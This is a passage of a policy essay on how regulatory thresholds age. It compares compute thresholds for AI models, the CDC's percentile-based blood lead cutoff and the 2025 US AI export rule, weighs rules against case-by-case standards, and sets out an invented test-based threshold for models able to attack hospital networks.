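California requires a yearly review of its threshold but leaves any change to the legislature, while the European Commission can change the EU's threshold but has no deadline for doing so. A law could combine the strengths of both by requiring the responsible agency to amend the threshold by a set date or publish its reasons for keeping it.

Both designs are predictable, because a developer can estimate its training compute before a run starts. They are also easy to avoid, because the developer can plan a run that ends just below the threshold. The old number stays in force until someone changes it.

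Indexing removes the need to act. Governments often raise tax brackets with inflation this way, and New York's first test for frontier models, based on the cost of compute, would have had a similar effect. If a threshold starts at *T*₀ and the formula multiplies it by *m* each year, then after *t* years it is

$$T_t = T_0\,m^{t}$$

Even a rough index can be far better than none. Suppose a legislature wants to cover only the leading models. It guesses that the largest training runs will grow threefold a year and raises its threshold at that rate. If the runs actually grow fourfold a year, after five years the threshold will be too low by a factor of (4/3)^5, or about 4. A fixed threshold would be too low by a factor of 4^5, or 1,024.

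But indexing a threshold in the wrong direction does more damage than leaving it fixed. If the legislature wants to cover a fixed level of ability, and training efficiency triples each year, the threshold should fall to a third of its value each year. After five years, a fixed threshold would be 243 times as high as it should be, and one that tripled each year would be about 59,000 times as high. A legislature that isn't sure of its purpose or the growth rate should make the formula expire after two or three years.

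### A percentile always finds the same share

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a percentile to decide which young children have unusually high levels of lead in their blood. The threshold is the 97.5th percentile for American children aged 1 to 5, so 2.5% of them are at or above it (Ruckart, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*). Doctors and health departments use it to decide whether to look for a source of lead in a child's home, and which communities need the most help. The CDC introduced the threshold in 2012 at 5 micrograms per decilitre and lowered it to 3.5 in 2021.

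Earlier cutoffs were much higher, at 60 in 1960, 30 in 1975 and 10 in 1991. Children's exposure also fell over roughly the same period, from a typical level (the geometric mean) of 15.2 in the late 1970s to 0.83 in 2011 to 2016. A level of 4 would have been far below average in 1978 but now puts a child in the top 2.5%.

A percentile threshold works poorly when everyone's level changes together. The table assumes that children's lead levels have a typical value of 0.83 and a 97.5th percentile of 3.5, and that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

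| Change in every child's level | New 97.5th percentile | Share at or above it | Share at or above a fixed 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 1.75 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| None | 3.5 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Doubles | 7.0 | 2.5% | 15% |

If exposure doubled, the same share of children would be above a recalculated percentile. A child whose blood lead level had doubled from 3 to 6 would be below the new value. A reader who saw only the 2.5% would not know that exposure had risen.

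The CDC's choice is still defensible. Ruckart and colleagues explain that the value is not a health-based standard and that scientists know of no safe level of lead. There is therefore no natural toxicological cutoff, and a percentile is a reasonable way to decide which children to help first while exposure is falling. An agency worried that exposure might rise again could use the lower of the old value and the new percentile, so that the cutoff could fall but never rise.

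Someone also has to recalculate a percentile. In 2012 an advisory committee recommended an update every four years, but the first update took nine years. By then that committee no longer existed, and a new one, set up under a 2016 law, recommended the change. On the assumptions in the table, the old value of 5 would have picked out only about 0.7% of children by the end of those nine years. CDC's *Blood Lead Reference Value* describes an analysis of new survey data every four years, but CDC still gives 3.5, based on data from 2015 to 2018.

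A moving cutoff can also fall below the measurement error that testing rules allow. When the CDC lowered its blood lead reference value to 3.5 micrograms per deciliter, laboratories could pass the federal proficiency test with results within 4 micrograms per deciliter or 10% of the correct figure, whichever was greater. A laboratory could therefore report anything from 0 to 7.5 for a child at exactly 3.5 and still be within the permitted error. Ruckart and colleagues write that laboratory methods are precise enough to measure 3.5, and suggest that the lower value might strengthen the case for a stricter proficiency test.

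For AI, a threshold set as a percentile or a distance from the leader has one big advantage: a steady workload. Kumar and Manning, for example, forecast about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. But those 15 could all be harmless or all be dangerous, and if they are dangerous, the next few models that fall outside the threshold may be too.

One company can also move such a threshold for everyone else. Suppose a rule covers models trained with at least a tenth as many operations as the largest training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a company then trains a model with 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and the rule immediately stops covering a rival's model trained with 2 × 10^26.

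### An export line that moved with the best open model

In January 2025 the US government wrote a relative threshold for AI into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of a closed AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more. (Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training. Developers publish them for open-weight models but not for closed ones.) The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, worried that if someone stole or diverted a copy, nobody could stop it spreading.

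The rule didn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models below a line set by the best open one. The bureau reasoned that nobody has an incentive to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free. In symbols, the threshold at time *t* was

$$T_t=\max\left(10^{26},\ \max_{s\le t} N_s\right)$$

where *N* is the number of operations needed to match the best open model of the day, using the most efficient published training methods. "An aggregate of widely used benchmarks" was to decide which models matched, though the bureau didn't name the benchmarks or their versions. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the scale as free to "float upwards" as developers publish better models.

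The inner maximum keeps the threshold from falling as algorithms improve, which the bureau specified "to provide certainty for this exclusion". This gives companies a stable limit, but the limit stops tracking ability. Suppose that matching the best open model takes 3 × 10^26 operations, and that new methods then halve the requirement. The threshold stays at 3 × 10^26, so a developer who uses the new methods can train a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 operations with the old ones, and still export it without a licence.

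The bureau describes its rule as exempting closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open one, but the regulation compares training operations. A company with secret, more efficient methods could use fewer operations to build a model that beats the best open one, and the regulation would exempt it. The bureau knew such methods existed, since it gave them as one reason closed models were ahead.

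Exporters had trouble knowing how the threshold applied to their models. They could classify a model themselves, using guidance from the bureau or any technical opinions published by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask the bureau. ArentFox Schiff suggested that exporters might find self-classification very difficult. If officials had published nothing, the threshold would still have moved in principle with every new open model, but nobody could have said with authority where it was.

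A threshold that follows open models makes sense for an export control, but it would be perverse for a domestic safety rule, because if someone published a dangerous model, every closed model less capable than that one would lose its safeguards.

The rule handled distillation better than the European and Californian laws do. If the output of an unpublished model made up more than a tenth of a new model's training, the bureau also counted the operations used to train the unpublished model. For the small distilled model described earlier, this raises the total from 7 × 10^23 operations to over 1.8 × 10^25, enough to cross the European threshold. A regulator could adopt this way of counting without adopting the rule's moving threshold.

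Nobody learned how the line would have worked in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The new administration objected to the burden on companies and to the treatment of dozens of countries as second-tier partners, and did not mention the benchmark comparison. The department sent a draft replacement to other agencies in February 2026 and withdrew it on March 13, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. The old rule went unenforced for 18 months after the announcement, until a new rule formally repealed it, effective November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting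 GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

The new rule uses a fixed number again. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that gives certain foreign companies, including Chinese ones, access to more than 12,000,000 units of processing performance. That equals about 2,500 chips that each just reach the January 2025 limit of 4,800 units. The bureau adds up capacity across linked data centres, so a company can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips between buildings that share the work. It can also require a licence below that total by informing a company that particular items pose an unacceptable risk.

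### Numbers that open an inquiry, and rules without numbers

The bureau can go below its own number, and the Commission can designate individual AI models, so both can correct the number when the facts call for it. *Hall* is similar in that a court must hear more evidence when the error range reaches 70, but the outcome remains open.

This design makes an out-of-date number less harmful. If crossing a line only triggers a two-month review, a cutoff that is somewhat too low wastes two months. But the benefit depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the European presumption the provider has it, and if officials have too little time to consider each provider's argument, the presumption becomes a fixed cutoff in practice. Nothing happens below the line unless officials notice a case themselves.

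A threshold that describes an ability, such as OpenAI's for cyberattacks, matches the purpose of a rule most closely. But an outsider can't tell from the wording alone whether a given model meets it. Somebody has to choose the tests, and at present that is usually the developer. A developer who wanted to stay below the threshold could choose a weak harness or a short time limit.

| Design | Does it track the purpose? | Known in advance? | Easiest way round it | Who keeps it current? | If nobody acts |
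|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, scheduled review | Well when new, then less each year | Yes | Stay just below it | The legislature | The number ages |
| Number an agency may amend | The same, with shorter gaps if the agency is willing | Yes, until the next change | Stay just below it, or lobby the agency | The agency | The number ages |
| Indexing | Only if the formula suits the purpose | Yes, if the rate is fixed | Stay just below it | Nobody, unless the formula fails | The number keeps moving, rightly or wrongly |
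| Relative line | Rank well, danger poorly | Partly, since it depends on others | Hide results, or move the leader | Whoever measures the field | The last known line ages, or nobody knows where the line is |
| Inquiry or presumption | Fairly well above the number | The trigger yes, the outcome no | Stay below it and avoid the inquiry | Officials, case by case | The number decides by itself |
| Described ability | Best | Least | Choose a weak test | Testers, continually | Old tests stop giving clear answers |

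### Clear lines or case-by-case judgement

Lawyers have long argued over rules and standards. A rule, such as an IQ cutoff of 70, settles in advance what counts, while a standard, such as "reasonable care" or "an unreasonable risk of an accident", leaves that to whoever decides the case.

Supporters of clear lines first argue that they are fair, because people can find out where they stand before they act, and two people with the same facts get the same result. As Justice Alito argued in *Hamm v. Smith*, judgement without a formula can become a contest between experts. That worry is greater for AI, because the developer usually knows far more about its model than the regulator does and can hire more experts, which gives it an advantage in any argument about what the model can do. It has less room to dispute an operation count. A line also protects officials from pressure, because a minister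 who wants to spare a national champion would have to publicly change the number for everyone.

Defenders of judgement reply that a fixed threshold misclassifies cases on both sides from the day it is set, and that the errors aren't random because people who know where the threshold is can plan around it. A developer can stop training a model just below the limit and give it more computing power when it is in use, whereas a prisoner can't easily change his childhood IQ scores. The regulated companies are the ones changing the technology, so they partly determine how fast the threshold ages. A threshold can also treat different cases as equal, such as two prisoners who both score 72 when one took a test with norms 20 years older than the other's.

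I find the economic version of this argument the most useful for thresholds that age. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to settle the details beforehand, while a standard takes more work each time someone applies it or predicts how others will. Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often.

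Ageing adds another cost, because lawmakers have to pay for the details again at each update. Suppose that writing the rule costs *R* more than writing the standard, that the rule saves *c* on every case, and that it lasts *L* years before it needs replacing. The rule is cheaper if the number of cases a year, *n*, satisfies

$$n>\frac{R}{c\,L}$$

Suppose a rule with a fixed number costs an extra $2 million to draft and saves $50,000 per case. If the number stays valid for 12 years, as the National Research Council wanted for IQ norms, the rule recovers the extra cost with four cases a year. If the number stays valid for one year, an optimistic estimate for an AI benchmark, the rule needs more than 40 cases that year to save money. The forecast for 2026 was only 32 new models above 10^25 operations.

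The dollar figures are invented, but the comparison between fields doesn't depend much on them. Social Security decides so many claims that a clear threshold is worth maintaining even if the agency has to update it every year. Regulators of the most advanced AI models have few cases and a threshold that ages quickly, so they can use more judgement in each case. Capital cases are also few, but the calculation leaves out the value to a prisoner of being treated like other prisoners, which favours a firmer rule than costs alone would.

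Recent proposals for AI, such as lighter duties for models that turn out to be less risky, mostly fall between the two camps. In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a workable measure for now and said it would consider better ones as they became available. I think the most promising approach is to use a number to select who gets examined and a described ability to decide the outcome, as long as the rule also fixes the test and the date.

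### One threshold written out in full

The following specification is invented. It is for a rule that requires extra safeguards for models that could attack hospitals.

| Part of the rule | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Cover any model that can break into an ordinary hospital's network, as hospitals are now defended, without human help |
| Who must test | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, counting the training of any unpublished teacher model, and any other developer the agency names |
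| Version and date | Edition 1.0, in force from January 1, 2027: 200 unpublished tasks on copies of hospital networks surveyed in 2026 |
| Conditions | Highest effort setting, one attempt per task, $500 of computing per task, and the better result from the agency's harness and the developer's |
| Cutoff and error band | 50% of tasks, with a band from 43% to 57% |
| Consequence | Above the band, safeguards apply. Within it, the agency has 60 days to decide. Below it, nothing follows unless the agency gives reasons for an inquiry |
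| Review | Every December, and within 90 days of a trigger |
| Default | If the agency misses a review by three months, edition 1.0 stays in force and safeguards apply to every model at 43% or above |

The band comes from the number of tasks. A model that succeeds half the time has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx 3.5\text{ points}$$

and 1.96 times that is 6.9 points. This assumes that the tasks are independent. If many of them depend on the same software flaw, the test is in effect shorter and the band should be wider. With 100 independent tasks it would run from 40% to 60%. The band covers random error only, so the agency needs the review triggers to catch drift.

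A review should start if an audit finds more than ten faulty tasks, which could move a score by 5 points, or if a new harness raises a cleared model's score by 7 points or more. A break-in at a real hospital with the help of a model below the band should also start a review, whatever the scores.

To check whether tasks have leaked, the agency can write 200 fresh ones and give both sets to some recent models and to some older models finished before edition 1.0 existed. The older models can't have memorised either set, so their scores show whether the new tasks are harder. If the recent models do 10 points worse on the fresh tasks and the older ones do equally well on both, the original tasks have probably leaked. For one model, 10 points is only about two standard errors, so the agency should average over several.

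Suppose a model scores 47% in March 2027. That score is inside the band, so the agency tests the model on another 200 unseen tasks, where it scores 52%. The combined score is 49.5%, give or take 4.9 points, which still doesn't settle the matter. The agency's experts then have to look at the failures. If the model usually gets into the network and then stalls at one step that a moderately skilled criminal could do for it, they should probably require the safeguards, even though the purpose refers to attacks without human help. If it fails in many unrelated ways, they should probably clear it.

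When the agency rebuilds the networks from a new survey, it keeps the 50% instead of converting it, because the rule is about present danger. If the agency only replaces leaked tasks and keeps the same networks, it should link the two editions so that the replacement doesn't shift the cutoff.

The default is deliberately cautious. If the agency is late, a developer whose models score in the forties loses the chance of clearance, so it has a reason to press for a new edition. If the old cutoff stayed in force instead, companies that benefited from it would have good reason to keep quiet. Letting the rule lapse would be even worse, because those companies could gain by delaying the review.

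The 50% is the hardest part to justify, because a criminal could use a much less reliable model. With a model that succeeds on 10% of hospitals, a criminal who attacks ten has about a 65% chance of getting into at least one. The agency would have to publish its reason for choosing 50% when it issues the rule, so that later reviewers can check whether that reason still holds.
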